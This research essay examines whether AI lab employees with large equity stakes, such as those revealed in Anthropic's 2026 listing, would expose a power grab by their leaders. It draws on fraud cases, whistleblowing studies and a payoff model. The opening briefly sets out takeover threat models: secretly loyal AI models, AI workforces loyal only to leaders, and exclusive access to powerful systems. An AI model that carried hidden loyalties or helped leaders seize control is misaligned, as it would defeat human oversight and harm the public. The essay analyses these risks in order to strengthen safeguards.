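# Whether AI lab staff who share in their lab's success would expose a power grab by its leaders

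## What employees in corporate fraud cases stood to gain, and why AI labs may differ

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some researchers worry that a lab's leaders could use those systems to take over a country. A power grab here means an attempt by a lab's leaders to use AI to gain illegitimate control over a state or society. *AI-enabled coups*, a report by the research group Forethought, which studies the arrival of very advanced AI, lists leaders of frontier AI projects alongside heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try to seize power. The report includes established democracies among the countries at risk.

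AI could make a power grab easier in several ways. Leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them. They could build secret, hard-to-detect loyalties into systems that other people use. Or a handful of people could keep exclusive access to systems that outdo human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. This has helped protect societies so far, but an AI workforce would remove some of that protection. As long as people still build and run the systems, though, a power grab would need somebody at the lab to train the model to obey the wrong person or set up private access, and a colleague could notice. That is why so many plans for preventing a power grab rely on lab staff to expose one.

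Exposing a power grab is a form of disclosure, or whistleblowing, which means giving evidence of wrongdoing by one's employer to someone able to act on it. For example, an engineer might hand a regulator the records of a secretly loyal model. Disclosure differs from public dissent, which is criticising the employer openly without revealing any concealed wrongdoing, as when an engineer signs an open letter against the company's strategy.

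### What a stake consists of

The problem is that the staff who could expose a power grab also benefit when the lab does well. An employee's stake is everything they stand to gain from the lab's success, including stock, position, status and influence.

Equity is pay in the form of company shares, or of rights whose value follows the share price. A stock option, for example, lets an employee buy a share later at a price fixed today, so it is worth something only if the share price ends up above that fixed price. If an engineer holds options to buy 10,000 shares at $5 each, they are worth $450,000 when the share price is $50 and nothing when it is $4.

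Employees usually do not own all the equity they are granted on the first day. It becomes theirs on a vesting schedule, often after a minimum period called a cliff. An engineer with a one-year cliff who leaves in month eleven keeps none of it. Losing equity by leaving, losing the job or breaking a condition is called forfeiture. If the company is private, even vested shares are hard to sell because they do not trade on a stock exchange. Staff then wait for a tender offer, a sale the company arranges so they can turn shares into cash.

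Employees who hold equity can therefore lose money in two ways if they disclose wrongdoing. Their employer may fire them, in which case they forfeit any unvested equity, and the news may lower the price of the rest. Leaders who give employees a share in the outcome to secure their silence or support are practising co-optation, but the employees' financial incentives are much the same even if nobody intended this.

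Employees at companies that broke the law have often faced this choice, so their conduct should help predict what AI lab staff would do. The standard objection is that employees in the famous cases gained little from the wrongdoing except that they kept their jobs, which makes them a poor guide to people whose silence could make them rich. The cases usually cited are Theranos, Volkswagen with its rigged diesel engines, Boeing with the 737 MAX, and Facebook, where the product manager Frances Haugen copied internal documents and took them to regulators and the press in 2021. The objection depends on what employees actually held, and their holdings at Theranos cast some doubt on it, while those at Enron cast much more.

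### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company, promised to run hundreds of tests on a single drop of blood. Tyler Shultz, who worked on its machines, recalls in an interview, Uproxx's *$400k And Years Of Harassment*, that each device could run only one test at a time and that staff taped the door shut when it would not close. The founder, Elizabeth Holmes, had a very large stake in the company. Between 2013 and 2015, she drew a salary of roughly $200,000 to $390,000 a year and exercised about 53.7 million stock options, according to a complaint against her by the American securities regulator, the SEC (2018).

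Shultz was far below that level. He had been a summer intern, and he worked as a research engineer for eight months before he spoke up, according to Kawasaki's *Tyler Shultz truth and consequences from the Theranos whistleblower*. His rank fits the usual claim well, but his family's ties to Theranos contradict it. His grandfather George Shultz, a former US Secretary of State, sat on the company's board and had told the family about a trust fund for his great-grandchildren, Tyler's future children. The fund consisted entirely of Theranos stock, 500,000 shares by Tyler's account to Uproxx, and he described himself as "definitely financially incentivized" to make the company a success.

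Theranos offered investors preferred shares at $17 each between February 2014 and March 2015, according to the law firm Hagens Berman. At that price, the trust would have been worth $8.5 million. This rough estimate is probably high, because the trust may have held a different class of share and neither class had a public market.

Shultz's shares, worth several million dollars on paper, were in his grandfather's trust and had nothing to do with his job. He could not forfeit them by quitting, but exposure of the company could make them worthless. He did not say in the interview when he learned of the trust, so it may not have influenced him at all in 2014, when he first took his concerns to a regulator. Still, it is incomplete to cite him as a junior employee with only a job to lose.

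The harm he suffered for speaking out is better documented. His family spent $400,000 to $500,000 on lawyers, who warned that a court case would cost about $2 million even if he won. He told Kawasaki that the company's side said he would never get a job again. Private investigators followed him, and for a time he slept with a knife under his mattress. When people asked him at twenty-six whether he would do it again, he answered "No way", but at thirty-two, with Holmes convicted, he had changed his mind. The family that paid for his lawyers had also given him his stake in Theranos, and a colleague with the same evidence but without such parents would have faced a different decision.

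Erika Cheung was closer to being that colleague. She joined Theranos at 22, straight from university, and quit her job as a lab associate seven months later, according to KQED's *Theranos Whistleblower Erika Cheung Thinks Elizabeth Holmes Should Spend Years in Prison*. At the trial, Holmes's lawyers emphasized how junior she had been, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*. Cheung had taken her concerns to George Shultz, who suggested she look for another job. She resigned and soon became an anonymous source for the Wall Street Journal, according to University of North Dakota's *Theranos whistleblower ethics above all including profit* (2024). People followed her. According to The Irish Times' *Theranos*, legal papers accusing her of revealing trade secrets reached her at her new workplace, and the company knew where she lived although she had told no one the address. She eventually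 moved to Hong Kong.

It is not known how much stock Cheung held, if any. American startups commonly make employees wait a year before any of their equity vests. If Theranos did the same, neither Cheung, after seven months there, nor Shultz, after eight, had any vested equity of their own to lose. Colleagues who had worked there for more than a year might have had some.

Adam Rosendorff, a much more senior source, directed the Theranos laboratory. John Carreyrou, the reporter who broke the story, called him "my first and most important source" in a tweet quoted in CBS News' *WSJ Reporter Carreyrou Heralds Former Theranos Lab Director's 'Courage'*. Rosendorff had believed that Theranos would be "the next Apple", according to ABC 17 News' *Former lab director who helped reporter break Theranos story*, which suggests that he expected to share in its success. His holdings are also unknown, and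 they matter more than Cheung's because he is the source whose rank would normally come with substantial equity.

Surekha Gangakhedkar joined in 2005, reported to Holmes for a time, and resigned in September 2013 because she was uncomfortable with plans to use the devices to test real patients, KION reported. She described this in court years later, under immunity. Most grants vest within eight years, so she may have had more equity at risk than Shultz or Cheung, but this is a guess based on her dates of employment.

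*Theranos whistleblowers reflect on failure of the Silicon Valley ‘unicorn’* (The Stanford Daily, 2019) reported that Shultz and Cheung told a Stanford audience the fake technology was an "open secret" among employees. An executive at Shultz's next company told him about a tall stack of résumés from people who wanted to leave Theranos. Very few of the many people trying to leave went to a regulator or a reporter. We can't tell whether stock contributed to their silence without knowing how much each of them held. Aggressive lawyers would explain it just as well.

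### Enron

Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, is a much clearer counterexample. Staff below the top executives had enormous sums tied to the share price. They saved for retirement through a 401(k) plan, an American account into which workers pay part of their salary and employers often add a matching contribution. Enron stock made up 62% of the plan's assets at the end of 2000, according to *The Enron Bankruptcy and Employer Stock in Retirement Plans* (Purcell, 2002), a briefing for the US Congress.

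The company estimated that employees had bought 89% of that stock themselves and that the rest came from its matching contributions. About 55% of the plan's assets were therefore Enron shares that staff had chosen to buy, and only about 7% were shares the company had given them. Enron did not have to co-opt these employees by giving them stock, because they had bought most of their stake out of their own pay.

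Enron shares peaked at $82 on January 26, 2001, according to Notre Dame News' *Ex-Enron Workers Assign Blame*. A year later they were worth less than 70 cents. Workers lost about $1 billion in their retirement accounts, according to CNN Money's *Saving your retirement* (2002). The Taipei Times (2001) reported that one man, Rinard, had 22 years of savings fall from $400,000 to about $35,000, and that a former information technology manager who had taken a pay cut to join Enron lost $75,000.

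Not all Enron employees could have sold their shares in time. Enron did not let employees under 50 sell the matching shares, and from October 26 to November 13, 2001, nobody could sell any shares in the plan while it changed administrators. The stock had already lost more than four fifths of its peak value by the day this lockout began, though accounts of the scandal emphasize the lockout, during which the price fell from $15.40 to $9.98. The larger problem was that staff still held the stock in the autumn of 2001. The company's chairman, Kenneth Lay, had contributed to this. He was selling his own shares, and as late as August 27 he e-mailed the workforce that the price would rise.

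So the claim that employees in fraud cases had little beyond a job at stake is false for Enron. This does not show that employees kept quiet to protect their money. Most of them probably did not know about the fraud. People who know that a company's accounts are fictitious do not usually put their pensions into it, and the 89% figure looks like the behaviour of people who trusted the company. An employee who did know would have had a strong financial reason to keep quiet until he had sold his shares, but not afterwards. Retirement account records do not show which employees knew.

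Enron's plan was not unusual in holding so much company stock. According to Purcell, it made up 91.5% of plan assets at Procter & Gamble, 81% at Coca-Cola and 77.4% at General Electric. Purcell writes that this appeals to employers partly because staff are less likely than other shareholders to sell when profits disappoint.

### Who exposes fraud, and what happens to them

To look beyond single cases, Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to cover every big American case from 1996 to 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2010). They started with 2,171 shareholder class actions and kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then excluded suits that courts had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million, along with some special categories, which left 216 cases. Strictly, these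 are alleged frauds, since the companies settled before any verdict.

For each case, Dyck and colleagues went through some 800 news articles to find whoever first set the exposure in motion. This strict test excludes Sherron Watkins, whom most people would name as the Enron whistleblower, because the scandal was already coming to light when her part in it became known. They credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal instead.

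In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own management or board brought the matter to light. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, or 17%, the largest share of any group. The 17% is often given as a share of all 216 cases, but the correct figure for that is 12%. Short sellers, who make money when a share price falls, exposed 22. Financial analysts exposed 21, the media and industry regulators 20 each, auditors 16 and the SEC 10. Employees rank first because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for it. The paper argues that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. People look to AI lab staff to expose a power grab for the same reasons.

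Among employees who exposed fraud and whose names are public, 82% alleged that, as a result, they were fired, quit under duress, or had their responsibilities changed significantly. In more than a third of the cases, the employee stayed anonymous (37% in the paper's detailed count, 45% in its introduction). Jim Alderson, who exposed fraud at the hospital company Quorum, moved between five towns in the next ten years. George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, later said that if he had it to do over again, he wouldn't.

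The people on the list include a trainee, a branch manager and some engineers, but also a chief executive, two chief financial officers, a corporate controller, a vice president and an assistant treasurer, so they were not all junior employees without equity. Some people do give up a great deal of money by speaking up. William Kerley, the chief financial officer of JDN Realty, put his losses at $19 million, counting legal costs and the lost job, and recovered $2.3 million in a lawsuit.

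But they may have had reasons other than conscience. Avoiding legal liability seems to have mattered in 35% of the named cases, which makes sense for finance staff, who may be prosecuted next if the fraud comes out some other way. Disclosure did not always protect them from punishment. Weston Smith, the HealthSouth vice president, got 27 months in prison and had to pay $6.9 million.

### What a reward does

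The study's most useful result concerns rewards for exposing fraud. A whistleblower reward is money that a public authority pays for information, usually as a percentage of the penalty. Under the False Claims Act, an American who reveals fraud against the federal government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Healthcare companies bill the government heavily, so their employees often qualify, while employees in most other industries do not. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of the others.

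The three settled reward cases in the sample paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waits of five to ten years. The prospect of such large rewards did not bring a flood of baseless accusations. Of the 30 healthcare suits in the original pool, 13 (43%) were discarded as frivolous, compared with 272 of 471 (58%) outside healthcare, so the healthcare suits were, if anything, of better quality.

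The gap between 41% and 14% is statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it remains after controlling for healthcare being a regulated industry or having flatter hierarchies. But the 41% is only 7 cases out of 17, and a rough 95% interval runs from 22% to 64%. Healthcare staff may also differ from other people in unmeasured ways, such as how they feel about harm to patients. The direction of the result seems believable, but its exact size is too uncertain to plan around.

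Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation did less than paying them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made it harder for American companies to retaliate against staff who report accounting fraud. Employees exposed 18% of the externally detected frauds that ended before the law passed, and 13% of those that ended afterwards. There were only 38 later cases, so the drop isn't evidence that the law backfired, but there is no sign that it helped either. "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" suggests that keeping a job is worth little to an employee whose colleagues shun them, and nothing if the company goes bankrupt.

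The study has much less evidence on equity itself. The 75th percentile of stock options per employee was $6,699, according to a footnote, so at three quarters of the companies the average employee held options worth less than that. The results did not change when the analysis allowed for the possibility that option holdings at the top quarter of companies motivated employees to speak. The reason for that test was that employees with options are partly shareholders, who are supposed to want fraud stopped. The worry about AI labs is the opposite, that equity would keep employees quiet. Neither effect shows up, which is unsurprising with holdings this small. Share prices fell by 20% on average in the two days around an exposure, and few people would keep a fraud secret to avoid losing 20% of $6,699, or about $1,340. Options can lose more than that, since they fall faster than shares.

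This is the best support for the usual claim. For the average employee of a large American company around 2000, equity pay was small compared with salary. But the claim doesn't hold for everybody, because it leaves out retirement accounts, senior staff and the occasional family trust. The companies that matter most may also differ from the average. Finance researchers have since found that firms that published false financial results, usually to raise the share price, had granted their staff more stock options than other firms.

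### The silent insiders

All these numbers come from frauds that somebody exposed. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their data omit frauds nobody caught and frauds that companies stopped so early that they never became public. The first omission seriously weakens the data as evidence on whether a stake keeps people quiet, because if large holdings do work as hush money, the frauds where they worked best are the least likely to appear among the 216 cases.

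The 17% is the share of exposures that began with an employee, but people keep reading it as the chance that an employee who knows about a fraud will talk. That chance could be much lower, as some invented numbers show. If ten employees knew about each of the 152 externally exposed frauds, and one person spoke in each of the 26 cases credited to employees, then 26 of the 1,520 people who knew set off an exposure, or 1.7%. If two more frauds stayed hidden for every one on the list, again with ten insiders each, then 4,560 people knew and the rate drops to 0.6%. The published 17% is the same in both cases.

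The record of what whistleblowers lost and gained has the same defect. People who spoke up presumably expected to be better off for it, financially or in conscience, so their losses probably understate what those who stayed silent feared. At Theranos, for example, Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff are famous because they talked, while most of the colleagues for whom the fraud was an open secret remain unnamed. There may also be an error in the other direction, because a journalist secretly tipped off by an employee would get the credit, so the true number of employee disclosures may be higher than 26. Nobody knows how large either error is.

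### Where an AI lab differs

Lab staff may have a much larger stake than employees in the fraud cases, with equity worth many times their annual pay. A 20% fall in a $5 million holding costs $1 million, and risking that much is a different kind of decision from risking $1,340.

A company committing fraud is usually hiding that it is worth less than it looks. A Theranos employee who knew the machines did not work could have worked out that his shares were probably worthless in the long run. The whistleblower Tyler Shultz believes the company "definitely would have gotten caught sooner or later" without him. Employees who stayed silent were protecting a stake that was going to vanish anyway, unless they could sell it first. In a power grab at an AI lab, the systems would work, perhaps extremely well, and the lab would be hiding what its leaders meant to do with them. If the leaders succeeded,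 the lab could become more valuable than any company has ever been, and a loyal employee's shares, position and influence might grow with it, though it is doubtful that the leaders would honour those shares afterwards.

Most of the employees in the fraud cases were weighing a salary, a career and perhaps a modest amount of stock against their conscience and the risk of prosecution. Even so, few of those who knew about the fraud seem to have spoken up. It is unclear how employees would behave if they stood to gain far more than a salary by staying silent.

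## Establishing what AI lab staff hold and on what terms

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, and the documents it had to publish give the best figures so far for what AI lab staff stand to gain. At the listing price, its employees held equity worth about $44 million each on average, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026). At most companies in Dyck and colleagues' fraud study, employees held options worth less than $6,699 each on average.

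How much an employee could lose depends on the terms of their stake as well as its total value. Of two people with $44 million each, one might be able to sell tomorrow, while the other would forfeit everything if the lab fired them. Measuring a stake properly therefore requires knowing how much the lab granted, how much of that has vested, how much the employee has already sold, what could make them lose the rest, and how much status comes with the job.

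### How much the labs have granted

Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Its final prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares, also lists staff equity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports options to buy 1.77 billion shares and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over a share once the employee has worked long enough. At $83 a share, that comes to $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees.

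That average needs two corrections. Employees must pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise their options, which lowers the figure by about $1 million per person before any tax. The count also leaves out shares that staff already own outright, which would raise the figure. The rules on early sales give a rough idea of how many there are. Anthropic planned to let its non-founder directors and officers, its consultants, and its current and former employees sell up to 10% of their combined shares and awards, or 316 million shares, from the first trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The group therefore held about 3.2 billion shares and awards, worth roughly $260 billion.

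After the listing, Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares outstanding, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). If every option and stock unit became a share, these awards would make up about 17% of the company. Convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, would lower that percentage slightly.

Nobody outside the company knows how much each person holds. Firoz, in *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires*, puts 600 employees above $100 million, while Fore puts at least 400 above it. Either way, the typical employee probably has much less than the $44 million average. For example, if 600 people averaged $250 million each, they would hold $150 billion, and the other 4,700 would average $17.5 million. The seven co-founders' holdings are additional. Each has about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s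 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At the listing price, that is $19.9 billion per founder.

The data on staff equity at OpenAI is much poorer. OpenAI confidentially filed draft listing documents with the SEC in June 2026 but had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In late October, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that people now expected the listing in 2027. Outsiders can learn nothing about staff equity from the filing until OpenAI makes it public.

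The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. This is one year's pay, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's $44 million, which is the value of several years of grants after an enormous rise in the share price. Older grants at OpenAI must have grown a lot too, since investors valued the company at $852 billion by the time it filed for an IPO, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

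Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta get shares in a much larger parent company. Alphabet, which owns Google, recorded $22.8 billion of stock pay in 2024 for about 183,000 employees, or $124,000 each. Meta recorded $16.7 billion for about 74,000, or $225,000 each. These averages include sales staff and data-centre technicians, so they are a poor guide to what AI researchers get. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the most elite researchers drove pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025.

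xAI belongs to SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions, so equity there now follows the price of a company that also launches rockets and runs satellites. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at $1.77 trillion. How much of that belongs to xAI staff is unclear.

### Sold, vested and unvested

According to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), investors valued Anthropic at $58 billion in May 2025 and $900 billion a year later. If an engineer received $2 million of stock units at the first valuation, they would be worth about $31 million at the second, 15.5 times as much.

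Dilution would make the true figure lower, because each time a company issues new shares, every existing share becomes a smaller fraction of the company. If new shares made up 20% of Anthropic by the end of that year, the engineer's grant would be worth $24.8 million. The rest of the example ignores dilution to keep the arithmetic simple.

Say the grant vests evenly over four years, so a quarter has vested after one year. Say also that the engineer sold 5% of the grant in early 2026, when Anthropic arranged a share sale after a funding round at a $350 billion valuation.

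| Part of the grant | Share of the grant | Worth | What could take it away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sold | 5% | $0.6 million in cash | Nothing that happens to the lab |
| Vested but unsold | 20% | $6.2 million | A fall in the share price |
| Unvested | 75% | $23.3 million | Leaving or dismissal, or a fall in the share price |

Only $600,000 of this engineer's apparent $30 million is safe. Being fired would cost them $23.3 million even if the share price didn't change, and each further month at the company is worth about $650,000. An early employee whose grants have all vested could hold far more and lose none of it if fired, but would lose more if the share price fell.

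None of Anthropic's 1.03 billion stock units had vested by November 19, 2026, according to EconoTimes. At $83 each, they were worth $85 billion, or about $16 million per employee. Some of the options are probably unvested too, so the average employee would probably forfeit more than $16 million by leaving or losing the job.

Anthropic has a six-month cliff, meaning that new employees must stay six months before their first shares vest. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, attributes this to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned two months short of the cliff. OpenAI dropped its own six-month cliff for new hires in December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported. The company wanted them to take on risky projects without worrying that it might fire them before their first shares vested. The same worry would weigh on a new employee thinking of reporting their employer.

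Some researchers who move between labs keep shares in the old one, as Coxon did in OpenAI. A disclosure that damages their current employer could raise the value of those shares, so their stake in any single lab is an imperfect measure of what they would lose.

### Selling the shares

While a lab is private, its staff depend on tender offers to sell their shares. Wilson cites an estimate by The Information that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold $14 billion of shares this way over five years. OpenAI's employees received more than $9 billion from at least eight such sales, and in June 2026 the company was planning another. Anthropic held its first only in May 2025.

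So less than $5 billion is left for Anthropic's staff and for investors in both companies. Even if Anthropic's staff had received all of it, that would be about 2% of the $232.5 billion in options and stock units they held at the listing. Selling shares has made many people at both labs financially comfortable, but it has hardly reduced how much of the wealth of Anthropic's staff depends on the share price.

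After a listing, insiders are usually still bound by a lock-up, a period in which they have agreed not to sell. Fore reports that Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company announces its 2026 results. More shares would be released in stages over the following year, according to MarketWatch. Unless staff get other early releases, they can't sell at least 90% of their holdings until early 2027. SpaceX's lock-up is also staggered, with another 12.9 billion shares due to be released by mid-2027 after the first release, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

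The share price moves in the meantime. Anthropic shares fell 21% on November 20, from $111.50 at the open to $88.30 at the close. The average employee lost about $12 million on paper. Anthropic's staff have already seen, without any scandal, a loss about as large as the average one after a fraud is exposed.

Listed shares are easier to sell, but the law limits when employees can sell them. American law forbids insiders to trade on important information that the public lacks, so an engineer who discovered a power grab could not legally sell first and disclose it afterwards. The Standard reported that Anthropic considered making employees below the top executives sell through trading plans that fix sales in advance. An engineer who had set up such a plan before learning of the power grab could generally let the sales continue, and would have less at stake each month.

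Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta can sell their equity more easily because their stock units turn into publicly traded shares. They can sell each batch soon after it vests, except during blackout periods around financial results. An employee who does this has only their unvested stock units at risk.

DeepMind staff also stand to gain less from their lab's success. Alphabet was worth about $2 trillion in May 2025. For its shares to rise 15.5-fold, as Anthropic's valuation did within a year, Alphabet would have to be worth $31 trillion, about what the American economy produces annually. A DeepMind researcher can still forfeit a large unvested grant, but even spectacular success for the lab would multiply that grant's value far less than similar success would at a company that only does AI.

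### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff had to promise not to criticize the company to keep even their vested equity. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed this in Vox that month.

OpenAI staff held units that entitled them to part of the company's future profits. The documents governing those units let the company cancel them even after they had vested. OpenAI told departing staff that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. The release contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and forbade them to reveal that the promise existed.

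Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke up, therefore risked losing everything they had earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, took that risk by refusing to sign. Even people who signed and kept quiet needed OpenAI's cooperation to get their money, because the company could exclude them from tender offers.

Under ordinary forfeiture, an employee who leaves before vesting loses the same amount whether they talk or not. OpenAI's agreements discouraged disclosure more because they made the money depend on staying silent, with no end date.

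OpenAI backed down within a week. On May 18, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He also said he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that contained the cancellation powers and had Altman's signature on them. On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise bound both sides, and removed that promise from its standard departure papers.

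OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million in a tender offer but had capped former employees at $2 million. In June 2024 it said it would treat both groups alike, CNBC reported. The next month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards, according to the Washington Post.

OpenAI seems never to have used its power to cancel vested equity, but departing staff couldn't know that it wouldn't, so the threat could still have kept them quiet. Some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also contained clauses against criticising the company. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this in July 2024 and told the people who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns.

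In May and June 2024, OpenAI committed not to cancel vested equity, to stop using a standard clause against criticism, and to give equal access to tender offers. These commitments are the best public guide to its terms today, but they are only promises about how the company will behave. OpenAI has since changed its legal structure, and its draft listing documents are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the current equity plan still has a clause that lets the company cancel vested equity. That clause is the first thing to look for in the prospectus, when it comes out, to judge the incentives of OpenAI staff.

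### Status and influence

Status can't be valued the way shares can, so the best available evidence of it is what people can get done because of their position. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers with a lot of leverage over their employers. Staff at OpenAI say they helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

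A researcher who loses their job loses this influence inside the company the same day, however long they have worked there. But the most sought-after researchers could probably find a similar position at another lab, so they may have less to fear from dismissal than an ordinary engineer.

AI lab staff's freedom to speak has mostly covered public dissent, and it does not necessarily extend to disclosing sensitive information. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling such information, which anyone exposing a power grab would almost certainly have to handle.

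Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly in October, describes Class E shares, which give employees other than the co-founders votes on certain limited matters but no right to any money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. An employee who values that influence has something to lose that no estimate of equity includes.

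### Equity that staff have promised to give away

Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, more than $100 billion in total at the listing price. The pledges are not binding, according to Kanchwala's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth*. Other staff have also pledged shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that these pledges were worth billions of dollars and that the company would match them. Anthropic's job advertisements once offered to match donated equity three to one, on up to half of an employee's equity grant. Later advertisements offered to match it one to one, on up to a quarter of the grant.

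Pledged shares are still part of an employee's stake if the employee cares what happens to the money, and people who give away half their fortune usually care a lot.

Suppose an early hire with $100 million of equity pledges half of it under the three-for-one offer, and Anthropic pays its match in shares. She keeps $50 million, and her chosen charities can expect $200 million. If a disclosure lowers the share price by 20%, she loses $10 million and her charities lose $40 million. Without the pledge, she would lose $20 million. If she values a dollar for her charities as much as a dollar for herself, the pledge raises the cost of speaking up from $20 million to $50 million.

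Once an employee has transferred shares to a charity, neither the employer nor the employee can take them back. Shares under a non-binding pledge still belong to the employee, who can change their mind, so it is safer to count them as private wealth. If the pledged shares have not vested and the employee is dismissed, the donation is lost along with everything else the employee would forfeit.

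## Comparing the payoffs of silence and disclosure

An engineer who discovers that the lab's leaders are building a secretly loyal model can keep quiet or take the evidence to a regulator. Writing that choice as an inequality shows which parts of a stake in the lab matter and by how much. According to *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members have little to lose and a lot to gain by leaving it. A stake gives the engineer more to lose by leaving and something to gain if the plan works.

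### The terms of the choice

The engineer's unsold stake is worth V. If the lab fires the engineer, the engineer immediately loses F of this, mostly in unvested stock. The rest, V − F, loses value only if the wrongdoing comes out and the share price falls, by a fraction L. The wrongdoing might have come out anyway, so the engineer should count only e, the amount by which disclosure raises the chance of exposure. The expected loss on the remaining shares is then eL(V − F). Both V and F should include the status that the engineer would lose with the job, though nobody can price it well.

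Employees can't count on getting F back. Legislation does not explicitly protect equity, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, although there is some precedent for compensating the loss.

C is the career and legal harm from speaking up. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases picked at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43% to 57% of these people and helped the careers of 17% to 30%. The figures are ranges because some information was missing. The share helped is probably higher than among whistleblowers in general, because the people on such lists are famous.

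On the other side, disclosure cuts the plan's chance of success by b. M is the money value the engineer puts on stopping the plan, and G is what the engineer would gain if it succeeded. Stopping it is therefore worth M − G. Adding any reward R, the engineer should disclose when

b(M − G) + R > C + F + eL(V − F)

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. The engineer holds $10 million of unsold stock (V) and would lose $4 million of it if dismissed (F). Exposure would halve the share price (L = 0.5), and disclosure would make exposure 50 percentage points more likely (e = 0.5). Career and legal costs are $1 million (C), and there is no reward (R = 0). Disclosure would make the plan 20 percentage points less likely to succeed (b = 0.2), and success would bring the engineer $20 million (G).

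The $6 million of stock that survives dismissal loses 0.5 × 0.5 × $6 million = $1.5 million on average. Adding $4 million of forfeited stock and $1 million of other costs brings the cost of disclosure to $6.5 million. 0.2(M − $20 million) must therefore exceed $6.5 million, so M must exceed $52.5 million. For a colleague with no stake, V, F and G are all zero, so M need only exceed $5 million.

Few people have a price in mind for stopping a coup, but the engineer in this example is in effect deciding whether to give up $10.5 million (the $6.5 million of costs plus a 20% chance of $20 million) to make the plan 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. The colleague with no stake would have to give up $1 million for the same result. Some people would give up $1 million but not $10.5 million, so having a stake would keep them silent.

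Of the $52.5 million, $20 million comes from forfeiture, $20 million from the hoped-for gain, $7.5 million from the fall in the share price, and $5 million from career and legal costs. In this example, the share price matters much less than the rules on dismissal and what the engineer expects to gain from the lab's dominance.

The result is very sensitive to b. If b is 0.05 instead of 0.2 because the engineer thinks a regulator would probably ignore the evidence, M must exceed $150 million. Beri and Baker found that doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent in at least 40% of the real whistleblowing cases they studied.

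G is the least certain number. If the engineer doubts that the leaders would ever pay it and sets it to zero, the threshold falls to $32.5 million. The threshold could also be much higher than $52.5 million, because leaders who succeed despite a disclosure are unlikely to reward the person who made it. If the plan had a 50% chance of success before anyone spoke, an engineer whom the leaders identify gives up a 50% chance of $20 million instead of a 20% chance, and M must exceed $82.5 million.

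If M is below G, the engineer prefers the plan to succeed. Making disclosure more effective then makes it less attractive to the engineer, and lowering its costs will never be enough to change the decision without a reward.

If the plan might come to light without the engineer, the forfeited shares might have lost value anyway. A 30% chance of that lowers the cost of disclosure by $0.6 million, so M must exceed $49.5 million.

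### Conscience and delay

M presumably varies enormously between people. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have had a moral motive, and financial motives played a part in 27% of cases. This shows that people who speak out usually care about the wrongdoing. But the sample is little help in estimating how many employees care enough to speak out, since everyone in it did.

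The inequality also assumes that the engineer's conscience is about stopping the plan, so the engineer discounts M by the chance of making a difference. Someone else might speak because silence would make them complicit, even if they expected to fail. That motive works more like a reward they give themselves for speaking, and a low b doesn't weaken it. *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) models competing psychological theories of what drives whistleblowers and finds that the best policy depends on which of them is right. If most lab staff with a conscience would speak to avoid complicity, the thresholds above are too pessimistic.

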